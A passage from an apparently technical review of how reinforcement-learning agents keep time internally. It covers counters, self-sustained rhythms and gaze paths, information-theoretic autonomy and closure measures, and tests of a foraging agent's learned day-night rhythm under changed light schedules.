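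An agent also cannot easily use a single position to keep two independent counts. In a harder task, several ovens start at different times. Even the recurrent agents succeeded in only 79% of cases with two ovens and about 25% with three. They tracked the oven they had started better than the ones that started automatically. This may be because an agent can tie its movements to an event it triggers, but Pednekar and colleagues have not yet analysed the networks' internal activity.

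### Proposed tests

The following tests are proposals with predicted outcomes. Suppose an agent looks at a target 40 frames after a cue. Its timing could depend on its gaze path, an internal counter or an internal rhythm.

| Test | Gaze path | Internal counter | Internal rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gaze forward by ten frames' worth of path | Responds about ten frames early | Responds on time | Responds on time |
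| Make every gaze position look the same | Loses its timing | Responds on time | Responds on time |
| Leave out the next cue | Makes no timed response | Makes no timed response | Responds anyway |
| Hold every input constant after the cue | Makes no timed response | Responds once | Responds every 40 frames |

In the last test, the experimenter would have to record the agent's actions without letting them change the image. A feedforward agent would then choose actions with the same probabilities in every frame, so if it looked towards the target at all, it would do so at random times, with no peak at frame 40.

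Displacing the gaze could also show whether the recurrent agent uses both its counter and its gaze to keep time. If it relied equally on both during the reproduction, moving the gaze ten frames ahead along its usual path should make it respond about five frames early. The gaze should stay on that path, because an agent looking somewhere unfamiliar may fail for reasons unrelated to timing.

One could also test whether the environment serves as memory by training agents of several sizes with and without a visible gaze position, as Martin and colleagues did with their paths. If agents use gaze position to keep track of time, those that cannot see it should need a larger memory to reach the same accuracy.

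### Networks that track time without needing to

Activity that tracks time is weak evidence about how an agent keeps time. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained recurrent agents on two tasks. In one, the agent saw two stimuli and had to choose the one that lasted longer. In the other, it saw a stimulus on the left or right and, after a delay, had to choose the opposite side, which required memory but no timing.

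They then looked for units resembling two kinds of neuron found in animals. Time cells are active at particular moments in an interval, and ramping cells become steadily more or less active. Both kinds appeared in both tasks, although the timing task produced more ramping cells. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell and none met those for a ramping cell. This helps explain how the frozen LSTM layer could support timing, since even random connections produce activity that depends on elapsed time.

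The ramping cells seem to come from predicting value. Lin and colleagues trained some agents with separate networks for estimating value and choosing actions. Many of these runs failed. In the successful ones, the value network contained ramping cells, while the action network had almost none and oscillated instead.

Lin and colleagues' agents also developed a representation of time that their actions didn't require, which partly supports the idea that the forager's rhythm appeared early because its network was learning to predict value. But activity in their value network ramped, while activity in their action network oscillated, so value prediction does not always lead to a rhythm. The forager cannot show this difference because it uses one LSTM layer for everything.

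To find out whether the agents used these cells, Lin and colleagues disabled units in the network. When they set the chosen units to zero and let the rest of the network react, performance fell equally whether the units were time cells, ramping cells or random. When they instead replayed the normal activity of all the other units and removed only the chosen ones from the output, they had to remove many more before performance fell. Most of the drop in performance in the first test therefore came from disturbing the network's dynamics, and the time-tuned cells had no special role.

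Lin and colleagues also trained a decoder to read elapsed time from the network's activity during the stimuli. The decoder was as accurate in trials that the agent got wrong as in trials that it got right, which shows that good timing information is not enough for a correct choice. This does not prove that the agent ignored the information, because an agent could time both stimuli correctly and still compare them badly.

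In another version of the memory task, the agent could walk around during the delay. The units still seemed tuned to time, but they carried statistically significant information only about the agent's location. When an agent can move, a unit that seems to track time may instead be tracking where the agent is.

### When a self-sustained rhythm is worth having

Theories about biological clocks suggest that noise in the signal favours a self-sustained rhythm over a simpler timer, as does variation in the signal's timing when the required response stays the same.

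Monti and colleagues studied noise by comparing three model clocks. In the simplest, light activates a protein that otherwise returns to its inactive state. This protein behaves much like the number h, which follows the light and becomes constant when the light stops changing. In the second, many small molecular oscillators drift out of step without light. In the third, the oscillators keep one another in step, which produces a self-sustained clock.

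The self-sustained clock's advantage under noise comes from how strongly each clock depends on the light. Let ρ be the strength of this coupling. In a clock that needs the light, the size of the oscillation grows in proportion to ρ, but so does the noise it picks up, just as turning up a radio makes both the music and the hiss louder. Their ratio stays the same. A self-sustained clock sets the size of its own oscillation, while the noise it picks up grows only with √ρ:

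signal / noise ∝ 1/√ρ

Reducing the coupling to a quarter therefore doubles the ratio. The coupling can't fall to zero, because the clock's period rarely matches the day exactly, so the clock still needs correction. Noise inside the clock also favours stronger coupling. The formula holds only for weak coupling. Monti and colleagues expect that a clock that depends on the light could do better when coupling is strong and the only noise is internal.

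They found the same advantage in a general equation for oscillations near a Hopf bifurcation. As the parameter α rose from negative to positive, the system changed from a damped oscillator to a self-sustained one, and its state carried more information about the time. The gain was largest when the input was very noisy.

Motohide Seki and Hiroshi Ito studied varying day lengths in *Evolution of self-sustained circadian rhythms is facilitated by seasonal change of daylight*. They simulated networks of ten genes with 20 inhibitory links, in which light suppressed the first gene. In each generation, they removed one link at random and added another. They kept the new network if the tenth gene's activity matched a target curve at least as well as before. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and each condition had 1,000 runs.

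Seki and Ito selected the networks using only days with alternating light and dark, and tested them in constant conditions afterwards. A self-sustained rhythm could therefore spread only if it helped on ordinary days. Most of the evolved networks had no such rhythm when every day had 12 hours of light, but most of the best networks had one when the same network had to produce the same curve for days with between 8 and 16 hours of light.

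They attribute this to how the networks use light. When the day length changes, a network that needs light to oscillate changes its pattern, whereas a self-sustained network can keep its own pattern and be less influenced by the light. The advantage of self-sustained networks shrank when the target curve also changed with the day length.

The evolved rhythms were often only as general as the task required. When the curve had to peak at dawn, most of the best networks kept cycling in constant light but not in constant darkness, and when it had to peak at dusk, they tended to do the opposite. Similarly, the forager's rhythm was steadier through training in constant light than in constant darkness.

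Changing seasons cannot fully explain why self-sustained clocks evolve. Monti and colleagues point out that organisms near the equator also have them. In Seki and Ito's own simulations, such clocks sometimes evolved without seasons, for example when the curve had to have a sharp peak and a long flat trough.

### Which solution a trained agent finds

These theories do not transfer easily to agents with an LSTM layer. The simple timers in the gene simulations respond to light throughout the day, so an early dusk changes their pattern. An LSTM layer can instead start counting at dawn and use its gates to ignore the light afterwards. Its output could then follow the same curve from dawn whatever the length of the day. Varying day lengths might therefore favour the development of a rhythm much less strongly in an LSTM agent than in a gene network.

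The forager is also an awkward case for both theories, because it developed its rhythm with a noiseless signal and identical days.

The regularity of the task may matter more. The forager's days repeat, and so do the intervals of the video agent, whose oscillations continued on a blank screen. In Deverett and colleagues' task, the interval changes at random, and the recurrent agent developed a counter. A repeating task could favour a repeating process because the agent can reuse the same internal sequence. But Lin and colleagues found an exception to this pattern: oscillations in agents that had to wait through only a single delay.

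The experiments also differ in their learning algorithms, network types, rewards and inputs. Pednekar and colleagues' kitchen results suggest that the type of network matters. In a task that required exact timing, all their LSTM models learned at least one interval, while their continuous-time recurrent networks, a more biologically inspired design, consistently failed. With a looser timing window, the continuous-time networks learned five intervals in 83% of runs, compared with 42% for the LSTM networks.

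It is still unclear what makes training produce a counter, a rhythm or a path through the environment. An experiment could test this directly by training the same network with the same algorithm on four versions of the foraging task: one with identical days, one with a noisy light signal, one with slowly changing day lengths, and one with a random pause before each dawn. Repeating the training many times on each version, then holding all of the trained networks' inputs constant, would show how often each version produced a self-sustained rhythm.

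## Measuring internalisation with information theory

A clamping test shows whether a rhythm continues, but not how much an agent relies on its own state under normal conditions. A measure computed from ordinary recordings would let experimenters track that reliance through training and compare it across many networks. Information theory offers several candidate measures, all based on how well one can predict an agent's next internal state from its present state, the environment, or both.

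### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that X can take, each with probability p(x). A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. A variable that never changes has an entropy of zero.

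The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

MI(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when X and Y are independent. For someone who already knows a third variable Z, the further information that Y gives about X is

MI(X:Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

### Autonomy and closure

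Let S be the agent's internal state at one time step, E the state of the environment at the same step, and S′ the agent's state one step later. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed different measures for different situations. If the agent cannot influence the environment, they condition on the environment. In the version that uses only its present state, the measure is

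A0 = MI(S′:S|E)

This is how much the agent's present state adds to a prediction of its next state when one already knows the environment's state. If the agent fully controls its environment, conditioning would discount the agent's own effects, so they use

A\* = MI(S′:S)

When an agent and its environment influence each other, correlations alone do not show which is responsible. The forager cannot change the time of day, so A0 is suitable for its relation to the light. But it chooses where it stands, so the case becomes ambiguous if E also includes its position.

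A related measure, non-trivial informational closure, comes from earlier work by the same group. A system is informationally closed if the environment adds nothing to a prediction of its next state, so that MI(S′:E|S) = 0. A system that has nothing to do with its environment meets this condition trivially. The measure therefore also rewards information about the environment:

NTIC = MI(S′:E) − MI(S′:E|S)

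The definitions imply that NTIC = A\* − A0. A positive value is supposed to indicate that the agent models its environment, whether or not anyone can find an explicit model inside it.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The information that the agent's state and the environment provide about S′ can be unique, shared or synergistic. It is unique if only one of the two sources provides it. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate the other two kinds with letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If two letters contain the same message, either is enough, so the information is shared. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both, so the information is synergistic.

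Partial information decomposition splits the total accordingly:

MI(S′:S,E) = unique(S) + unique(E) + shared + synergistic

MI(S′:S) = unique(S) + shared

MI(S′:E) = unique(E) + shared

From these equations, Ingel and colleagues derive

A0 = unique(S) + synergistic

A\* = unique(S) + shared

NTIC = shared − synergistic

NTIC can therefore be negative. Suppose S and E are independent coin tosses, and S′ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about S′, but together they determine it. A\* is then 0, A0 is 1 bit and NTIC is −1 bit. Bertschinger and colleagues regarded synergy as an unsolved problem for their measures, because one cannot attribute its effects to the agent or the environment alone. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the unique part may be a better measure of autonomy than A0, but they leave the question open.

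Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition of what counts as shared. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, partly because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. Under the original definition, for example, two independent bits share one bit of information about a target that is simply the pair of them. The choice of definition affects how A0 divides into unique and synergistic parts, but not the values of A0, A\* or NTIC, which use only ordinary mutual information. Ingel and colleagues used two of the definitions and got qualitatively similar results.

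### A copier and a clock with the same scores

Suppose an environment cycles through dawn, noon, dusk and midnight, one phase per step. One agent, the copier, always takes the environment's present phase as its next state. Another, the clock, ignores the environment and goes through the four phases by itself. The clock is set so that its state always matches the copier's.

| Environment E | Agent's state S | Agent's next state S′ |
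|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Midnight | Dawn |
| Noon | Dawn | Noon |
| Dusk | Noon | Dusk |
| Midnight | Dusk | Midnight |

This table describes both agents. All four rows are equally likely, so S′ has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing E removes all of this uncertainty, so S adds no information and A0 = 0. Knowing S also removes all of it, so A\* = 2 bits. MI(S′:E) is 2 bits and MI(S′:E|S) is 0, so NTIC is 2 bits. The copier and the clock get the same three scores, although the copier only reacts and the clock does not react at all.

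A longer recording would not help, because the two agents produce the same sequence forever. In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019) describe the general problem, which is that a system can reach closure either by internalising the environment's dynamics or by passively copying an environment that is itself predictable. They credit this distinction to Bertschinger's group.

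The experimenter has to intervene to tell the copier from the clock. If the experimenter replaces dusk with dawn for one step, the copier's next state is dawn and the clock's is dusk. The experimenter can also pair each of the agent's four states with each of the four phases equally often, and recompute the measures from the results.

| Agent | A0 | A\* | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, undisturbed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
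| Clock, undisturbed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copier, with S and E set independently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock, with S and E set independently | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When S and E are set independently, A0 and A\* distinguish the two agents completely, but NTIC falls to zero for both because the intervention destroys the match between agent and environment that NTIC measures. The intervention can therefore be used to identify what drives an agent, but only the undisturbed recording can be used to test whether the agent matches its environment.

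Bertschinger and colleagues defined a "causal" version of their autonomy measure for cases where we know how the agent and environment interact. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares several such measures. Some set the agent to every possible state equally often, while others use each state as often as it normally occurs. The second approach seems safer for a recurrent network, because training may never have shaped how the network behaves from an arbitrary hidden state. One could record hidden states and observations during normal runs, pair them at random, and run the network for one step from each pair.

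A one-step test is still too short to identify a self-sustained rhythm. The number h that slowly follows the daylight signal would score highly on autonomy, because its current value determines its next one to within 0.1 whatever the light does. Only an intervention that lasts many steps, such as clamping, can show that the light drives its oscillation.

### When the agent sees only part of the cycle

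The copier does so well because it sees the whole phase, whereas the forager sees only a daylight signal that changes every twenty steps. The table below compares an agent that copies this signal with two agents that track all 40 phases, one with a counter that restarts at each dawn and the other with a self-sustained rhythm. The values are in bits, calculated for a perfectly regular day, and E can stand for either the phase or the signal.

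| Agent | A0, E = phase | A0, E = signal | NTIC, E = phase | NTIC, E = signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Counter restarted at dawn | 0 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1 |
| Self-sustained rhythm | 0 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1 |

The copier can hold only 1 bit, and 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain about its next value because the signal sometimes changes. An agent that tracks the phase holds log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. NTIC therefore separates copying from tracking when the environment is partly hidden. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that if the environment is more predictable than the agent's observations, an agent that mirrors the environment can reach a higher NTIC than one that copies what it observes.

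But the counter and the rhythm still have the same scores everywhere. A high NTIC in the forager would rule out Ruth's method but would not distinguish Tomas's from Ines's.

A0 also depends heavily on how the environment E is defined. For the agents that track the phase, A0 is 0 if E is the phase and 4.32 bits if E is the signal. Albantakis uses the agent's sensors in place of the environment, which corresponds to the signal columns. Conditioning on the last twenty signal readings instead of one reduces A0 to 0, because twenty readings are enough to work out the phase. Whether an agent's memory of past signals should count as autonomy is a matter of definition, and Albantakis treats it as an open question.

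### The repeating-pattern experiment

Ingel and colleagues tried the measures on trained networks. In their main task, the environment repeats the pattern 2-1-1, and the agent has to produce the current symbol. It gains 1 point for a correct symbol and loses 0.9 for a wrong one. The environment hides each full pass through the pattern with probability h, and the agent observes only zeros during a hidden pass.

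The agent was a deep Q-network with an LSTM layer of 32 units. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 networks from different random starting weights for each value of h from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They froze the weights every 100 training steps, ran 20 episodes of 30 steps, and computed the measures from those 600 steps.

In one run with h = 0.9, success began at roughly two thirds, the rate from always choosing 1. NTIC rose as success approached 100%. Almost all of this NTIC was shared information, since the synergistic part stayed close to zero. Across the 30 networks, shared information followed success more closely when h was higher.

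Copying cannot explain most of this, because at h = 0.9 the agent sees the pattern in only a tenth of the passes. About a third of 30-step episodes would contain no visible pass, so an agent with a nearly perfect score must be able to produce the pattern for a whole episode while its input is constant. These episodes are in effect short clamping tests that occur naturally in training.

At the end of training, A0 made up only a small share of the total information MI(S′:S,E) when h was 0.5 or less, but most of it when h was higher. Ingel and colleagues conclude that agents become more autonomous when observations are scarce. However, A0 itself fell, and its share grew only because the total fell faster.

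Reading A0 as internalisation of the pattern is also a problem, because E in their analysis includes the current position in the pattern as well as whether the pass is visible. An agent whose memory held only this position would have an A0 of zero, like the four-phase clock. The A0 they measured must therefore reflect something else, such as a trace of whether the previous pass was visible, or errors in the estimate. Shared information and NTIC come closer to measuring what this task requires the agent to internalise.

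### False observations and a changed pattern

Ingel and colleagues tested whether the measures predict behaviour by disturbing the trained agents in two ways. In one, they replaced visible symbols with the wrong one 20% of the time, expecting agents that relied on memory to be less affected. The unique information in the agent's state, measured without the disturbance, correlated with success under it, more strongly at higher h.

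This fits the idea that memory protects against false observations, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. At h = 0.9, only a tenth of the symbols are visible, so the disturbance falsifies 2% of all observations. A false symbol could disrupt the memory for several steps, but success under the disturbance is probably still close to success without it. The correlation also pools measurements from throughout training, and success and unique information may both rise simply because the agent is learning. The drop in success caused by the false symbols would be a better measure of robustness.

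They also changed the pattern from 2-1-1 to 2-2-2. In most cases, the agents copied the new pattern perfectly when they could see it and produced the old one when they could not. The same agent therefore both reacts to its environment and has internalised a regularity of it, and which one controls its actions depends on whether it can see the pattern.

As Ingel and colleagues expected, the information measures had no interesting relationship with success in this test. A simple calculation suggests that agents that behave in this way have almost no differences in success for any measure to predict. The old and new patterns agree in one position out of three, so every such agent succeeds in a fraction (1 − h) + h/3 of steps, which is 40% at h = 0.9.

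### Bins and sample size

The formulas require variables with a limited number of values, but an LSTM's activity is continuous. Ingel and colleagues therefore divided the range of its values into 15 bins of equal width, which can hold at most 3.9 bits. That is enough for a pattern of three symbols, but too little to represent the forager's 40 phases. The range runs from the smallest to the largest value in the data, so a single extreme value can widen every bin and put most of the activity into a few of them.

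More bins would need more data. Fifteen values each for S and S′ and six environment states already give 1,350 possible combinations, more than twice the 600 recorded steps. At h = 0.9, each visible position in the pattern comes up only about twenty times. Ingel and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting how often each combination occurred. With so few samples, this method tends to overestimate mutual information because coincidences look like real dependence.

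A simple control would be to shuffle the recorded values of S among steps with the same environment state and compute A0 again. Shuffling breaks any real link between S and S′ that E does not explain, so any A0 that remains is an artefact of the small sample.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, fits a regression instead of counting. A variable counts as autonomous to the extent that its own past improves a prediction of its future beyond what the environment's past provides. This is easier to estimate, but it does not help with the copier and the clock, since the environment's past already predicts both perfectly.

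### What counts as the agent's state

Even perfect estimates depend on which part of the agent the experimenter records. Suppose the experimenter measures only one unit of the four-phase clock, and its activity runs 0, 1, 0, −1. The value 0 occurs twice per cycle, once before a rise and once before a fall. A\* and NTIC then drop from 2 bits to 1. MI(S′:E|S) rises from 0 to half a bit, as if information were flowing in from the environment, although the environment still has no effect on the clock. Recording a second unit, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the first, would restore the original values.

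If an agent has no memory, the experimenter has to define its state. Ingel and colleagues also trained agents on a five-by-five grid in which food appeared in the corners. An agent gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. They first used the agent's location as its state, but the results were hard to interpret, so they switched to the set of corners it was heading towards.

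Ingel and colleagues think NTIC rose during training because the agent's destination came to match the position of the food. They prefer this simpler explanation to growing internalisation, which a rise in NTIC would normally suggest. When the food had only a 4% chance of disappearing at each step, the best policy was always to go after it, and the unique information in the agent's state fell to zero. An agent that only follows what it sees can therefore have a high NTIC.

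It can also come from a record of the past. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, calculated NTIC for an ideal learner that estimates the probabilities of random events, such as the tosses of a coin. The learner's state is just a count of each outcome. They used a version of the measure that covers all past observations, for which

NTIC = H(counts) − H(one observation)

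For a fair coin, this gives about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses and 6.7 bits after 10,000, and it grows without limit. The learner never becomes closed, because every toss brings one bit of new information. Albantakis likewise warns that a large NTIC does not guarantee a small flow of information from the environment, and treats the two as complementary measures.

If the measure includes only the latest toss, NTIC for the same learner approaches −1 bit, because the new count depends on both the old count and the new toss. The sign of NTIC can thus depend on how much of the past the measure includes. Ingel and colleagues used only the present state of the environment.

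### What a single number leaves out

A single number also averages over situations in which the agent behaves differently. The agents in the pattern task copy the pattern when they can see it and rely on memory when they cannot. The forager can react to the light in the morning but has to anticipate the dark in the evening. Computing the measures separately for visible and hidden passes, or for each part of the day, would distinguish these cases but leave fewer samples for each estimate.

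One could also try to find out which units carry the information, but the number of parts in the full decomposition grows too quickly. Two sources give four parts, three give 18, and six give more than 7.8 million. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) considers the full calculation intractable for six or more variables, and the forager's LSTM layer has 128 cells. The paper recommends computing only the parts of interest.

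Albantakis points out that the scores also depend on the task and on which states the agent visits, so they are not properties of the agent alone. This dependence limits what one can build on them. Chang and colleagues propose that any process is conscious if it has a positive NTIC and is informationally closed to the finer-grained processes beneath it. They concede that their theory does not yet determine a unique environment for a given process, and two independent processes taken together also have a positive NTIC.

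None of the three measures includes the agent's actions. An LSTM layer could track the phase perfectly and score 5.32 bits even if the layers after it did not use it. A natural addition would be the mutual information between the internal state and the action, given the current observation. This is also a correlation and can mislead in the same way as the other measures, so it could not replace an intervention on the hidden state.

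## How far the learned rhythm carries beyond training

Every training episode gave the forager the same four days, each with 20 light steps and 20 dark ones. An agent that copes with one change to this schedule may fail at another. Besides the single shifts, Labash and colleagues tried three lasting changes, with the weights frozen throughout. They ran the agent for longer, lengthened the whole cycle, and changed how much of the cycle was light.

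| Test | Light and dark steps per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight days instead of four | 20 and 20 | Gets home as punctually as before, but sets out a few steps late from day 5 |
| Longer cycle | 23 and 23 | The LSTM layer follows the new period, but the agent leaves the food too early |
| Shorter days | 17 and 23 | Leaves the food at nearly the best time |
| Longer days | 23 and 17 | Leaves the food at nearly the best time |

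### Eight days instead of four

On day 8, the agent left home at the fourth light step instead of the first. New food items appear about two steps apart, so an agent that leaves three steps late would miss one or two of the roughly five items it could expect in a day. Labash and colleagues call the reward near maximal, which may overstate it for the later days.

The late start also shows that the agent does more in the morning than react to the light. The light comes on at the first step of day 8, as it does on day 1, and an agent that only reacted to it would leave at once. Something in the hidden state must be delaying the agent's departure.

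The hidden state also seems to carry more than the time of day. The dip in the LSTM layer's activation comes on the fourth night, when training episodes ended, so the network must have some trace of how long the run has lasted. Labash and colleagues suggest that a lack of training pressure causes the dip. Another possible cause is that the network learned to predict the end of the episode. During the first three nights, its estimate of future reward includes the next morning's food. If the training code counted no reward after step 160, the estimate on the fourth night would not include that food. The published formula for the training target does not show how the last step is handled. Training on episodes of random length should remove the dip under either explanation.

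Recurrent language models, which predict the next piece of a text, have a similar problem. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied models that start every text from an empty state and often predict worse beyond the length they trained on. In one model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of the state's values had almost doubled by token 8,192. They propose that the models overfit to the states that occur early in a text and later reach states they never trained on. Starting each text from the final state of a different text during 100 extra training steps was enough for good predictions up to about 32,000 tokens.

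A stable cycle would largely protect the forager from this problem. If its hidden state follows the same loop every day, the network will already have visited all of day 100's states on day 8. But the dip on the fourth night suggests the network had not fully settled by then. A run of a hundred days would show whether the late starts get worse.

Agents that perform alike at the training length can perform differently in longer tests. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares several kinds of memory in agents trained on tasks of at most 500 steps. At that length, an agent that kept rewriting a fixed-size summary scored about as well as agents whose memory grew with their history. On tasks eight times longer, it maintained its performance while the agents with growing memories got worse. These tasks tested adaptation to a hidden task, not timing, but the results are a reason for caution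 about the forager, whose longest reported run is eight days.

### Following a longer cycle

The 46-step test changes the period of the light cycle, which a longer run does not. The network's activity took on the new period, but a contractive network's activity would too. A self-sustained clock has its own period, so the light has to shift it every day to keep it on a different one, and can shift it only so far. *Clocks in the Wild* defines the range of entrainment as the set of periods that a clock can follow at a given signal strength.

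The map of daily corrections needs one more term to cover this case. If the clock's own period is τ and the environment's is T, the number of steps e by which the clock is ahead changes as

e(n+1) = e(n) + (T − τ) + R(e(n))

With τ = 40 and T = 46, the clock gains six steps in every cycle. It can settle only where the light delays it by six steps, so R(e) = −6. At zero error the light makes no correction, so the clock has to settle at some other phase, ahead of the environment. If R follows a sine wave whose largest shift is A steps, the clock settles where

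A sin(2πe/40) = 6

The following values are illustrative and do not come from the foraging agent.

| Largest shift per cycle (A) | Periods the clock can follow | Lead in a 46-step world |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 steps | 37.5 to 42.5 | Never settles |
| 6.5 steps | 33.5 to 46.5 | 7.5 steps |
| 8 steps | 32 to 48 | 5.4 steps |
| 12 steps | 28 to 52 | 3.3 steps |

The clock in the first row would gain between 3.5 and 8.5 steps each cycle. Its error would go through the full range of possible values about once every seven cycles, so on some days the agent would forage in the dark.

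The other clocks settle because small deviations from the displaced phase shrink. This stability keeps the rhythm regular, but in the 46-step world the clock arrives too soon at the phase for leaving the food.

The clock's lead grows as the period approaches the limit of the range, where it reaches ten steps, or a quarter of the clock's cycle. With periods shorter than 40 steps, the clock would lag by up to ten steps, so the total variation is about half a cycle. *Human Chronotypes from a Theoretical Perspective* finds that this total is roughly the same for any signal strength. A stronger signal spreads the variation over a wider range of periods, so each extra step in the period shifts the clock by less.

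If the forager's clock really locked to 46 steps, light must be able to delay it by at least six steps per cycle. The sine wave used as an example earlier, with a slope of −0.4, shifts the clock by at most 2.5 steps, so the forager probably corrects itself more strongly. If the largest shift were 6.5 steps (A = 6.5), a ten-step error would shrink to 3.5 steps after one cycle and to 0.1 after two, close to the recovery that Labash and colleagues saw after a single shift.

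A single step of light or darkness shifted the rhythm by at most about three steps, so a six-step delay would have to build up over several steps. The phase response curves cannot confirm that it does. *Theoretical chronobiology of circadian timing* warns that a clock's shift after a single pulse can be a poor guide to its behaviour under a periodic signal, for instance when its amplitude recovers slowly.

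A more informative test would find the period at which the forager stops following the light. A contractive network would have no such limit, so finding one would be further evidence of a self-sustained rhythm. The test should run for more than 320 steps, which contain only about seven 46-step cycles, because a clock driven just outside the range of periods it can follow can stay nearly in step for a while before it slips.

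### Changing the length of the day

In the last two tests the cycle stayed at 40 steps, but the light lasted 17 or 23 of them. This changes the interval between dawn and dusk, so it can show whether the agent times its departure from dawn or from dusk.

Suppose the agent normally leaves the food at step 15 of a 20-step day, and the best time to leave is always five steps before dusk. The table below shows how far off three simple rules would be. The third rule uses a clock that stays aligned with the middle of the light period.

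| Rule for leaving the food | 17 light, 23 dark | 23 light, 17 dark | 23 light, 23 dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps after dawn | 3 steps late | 3 steps early | 3 steps early |
| 35 steps after the last dusk | On time | On time | 6 steps early |
| Clock aligned with the middle of the day | 1.5 steps late | 1.5 steps early | 1.5 steps early, plus the clock's lead |

All three rules make the agent leave too early in the 46-step world. Labash and colleagues attribute this to the shifted phase of the rhythm, but an agent that counted 15 steps from dawn would also leave early, because the day is longer than the days it trained on. The exact number of steps before the agent leaves would help to distinguish these explanations.

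The 17-step days separate these explanations better. A counter that starts at dawn would make the agent leave three steps late, incurring up to 7.5 points in penalties, more than it can expect to earn from food in a day. Labash and colleagues could hardly have called that near optimal, so the result is further evidence against such a counter. A counter that starts at dusk would pass both tests at the 40-step period, but the early exit after the single long day already counts against it. A clock that responds to both dawn and dusk would fit all of these results, if an error of a step or two still counts as near optimal.

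These tests changed either the period or the share of the cycle that is light. *A Theoretical Study on Seasonality* presents a model clock whose range of entrainment depends on that share. The forager might therefore follow a 46-step cycle with equal days and nights but not one with short days and long nights.

### How much of this came from training

Labash and colleagues describe the agent's robustness to shifts as "not foreseeable from the training experiences". Training contained no shifts, so the agent cannot have learned its response from examples of them, but something in training may still have favoured a rhythm that corrects itself.

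Each episode presumably began with an empty hidden state, as is usual, and the network had to move from there into the right rhythm. This may have favoured a rhythm that the network would settle into from other states too. This pressure was probably weak because every episode also began at dawn, so a network could learn one fixed path from the empty state without learning to recover from a wrong phase.

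Disturbances during the episode probably mattered more. The LSTM layer receives the positions of the agent and the food along with the daylight signal, and these positions differed in every episode because of random actions and random food placement. If they push the rhythm slightly off, the network will predict future reward less accurately until the rhythm is corrected. The daylight signal is the only input that reliably indicates the time, so training would favour a network that uses dawn and dusk to correct its phase. Such a network would also readjust after a shift.

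The weights also kept changing during training. A rhythm whose period drifted from 40 to 40.5 steps would be 1.5 steps off after three days if the light did not correct it.

There is also a general reason to expect readjustment. Unless R is constant, it must fall somewhere, because it repeats after a full cycle. The clock has a stable phase wherever R falls, not too steeply, through the value that cancels the period mismatch. An oscillator that has nearly the right period and responds at all to the light will therefore usually lock to the light cycle, and training only has to link the right actions to the phase where it settles. On this view, the ability to readjust comes mostly from having such an oscillator. This partly agrees with Labash and colleagues, who credit the stability of the learned cycle, but it also means someone who knew the network had developed an oscillator could have predicted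 the result.

Training does not guarantee this ability, since the network trained with a penalty on its weights kept a rhythm but failed to readjust. Training on varied days might favour a self-sustained rhythm more strongly, but may also make it somewhat less precise. In *Evolution of self-sustained circadian rhythms is facilitated by seasonal change of daylight*, the gene networks that evolved under five day lengths matched their target curve less well on average than those that evolved under one.

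An experiment could separate the effects of the starting state from those of the disturbances. In half of the networks, the LSTM layer would receive only the daylight signal, and the positions would enter after it. With fixed weights, the hidden states of these networks would then go through the same sequence in every episode, however randomly the agent moved. Within each group, half of the networks would start training episodes from an empty state and the other half from a hidden state saved at a random time of day, much like the method of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu.

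The experimenter would train many networks of each kind and then shift the light schedule. The most informative group would be the one trained with empty starting states and no disturbance from the positions. If these networks kept a rhythm and readjusted as well as the others, neither non-empty starting states nor disturbance from the positions would be needed to explain the robustness. If they kept a rhythm but could not readjust, that would be good evidence that ordinary training had supplied the pressure to readjust.

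### When the world drops the rhythm

The forager's rhythm helps only while day and night alternate. In permanent day, staying out carries no penalty, but the agent still left the food area about once every 40 steps. This shows both that the rhythm is internal and that it can mislead the agent.

By a rough estimate, an agent that only reacted to the light could collect about 20 items in 40 steps of permanent day, at two steps per item. Even from the nearest food cell, walking home and straight back takes eight steps, enough time to collect about four items. An agent that stayed at home for its usual night and collected only its usual five items would end up with about 15 fewer than the reactive agent.

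The first trip home is reasonable. After four regular days, an agent has good reason to expect night, and it would lose 7.5 to 10 points by waiting at the nearest food cell until dark. If an unnecessary trip means missing four items, going home is worthwhile whenever the chance of nightfall is above roughly one in three. But once the light has stayed on for 60 or 100 steps, the agent has good evidence that the schedule has changed. Its network apparently cannot use this evidence to suppress the rhythm, at least within the four clamped days.

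Ingel and colleagues' agents had a similar problem when they kept producing an old pattern whenever the new one was hidden. A rule change could be worse for Pednekar and colleagues' video agent, because nothing in the video would reveal it. They trained each agent on a single interval and did not test it on another. If the correct frames changed from every fourth to every fifth, an agent that kept its old rhythm for twenty frames would make one correct mark and four wrong ones and miss three intervals, for a score of −6. With frozen weights, it could not improve.

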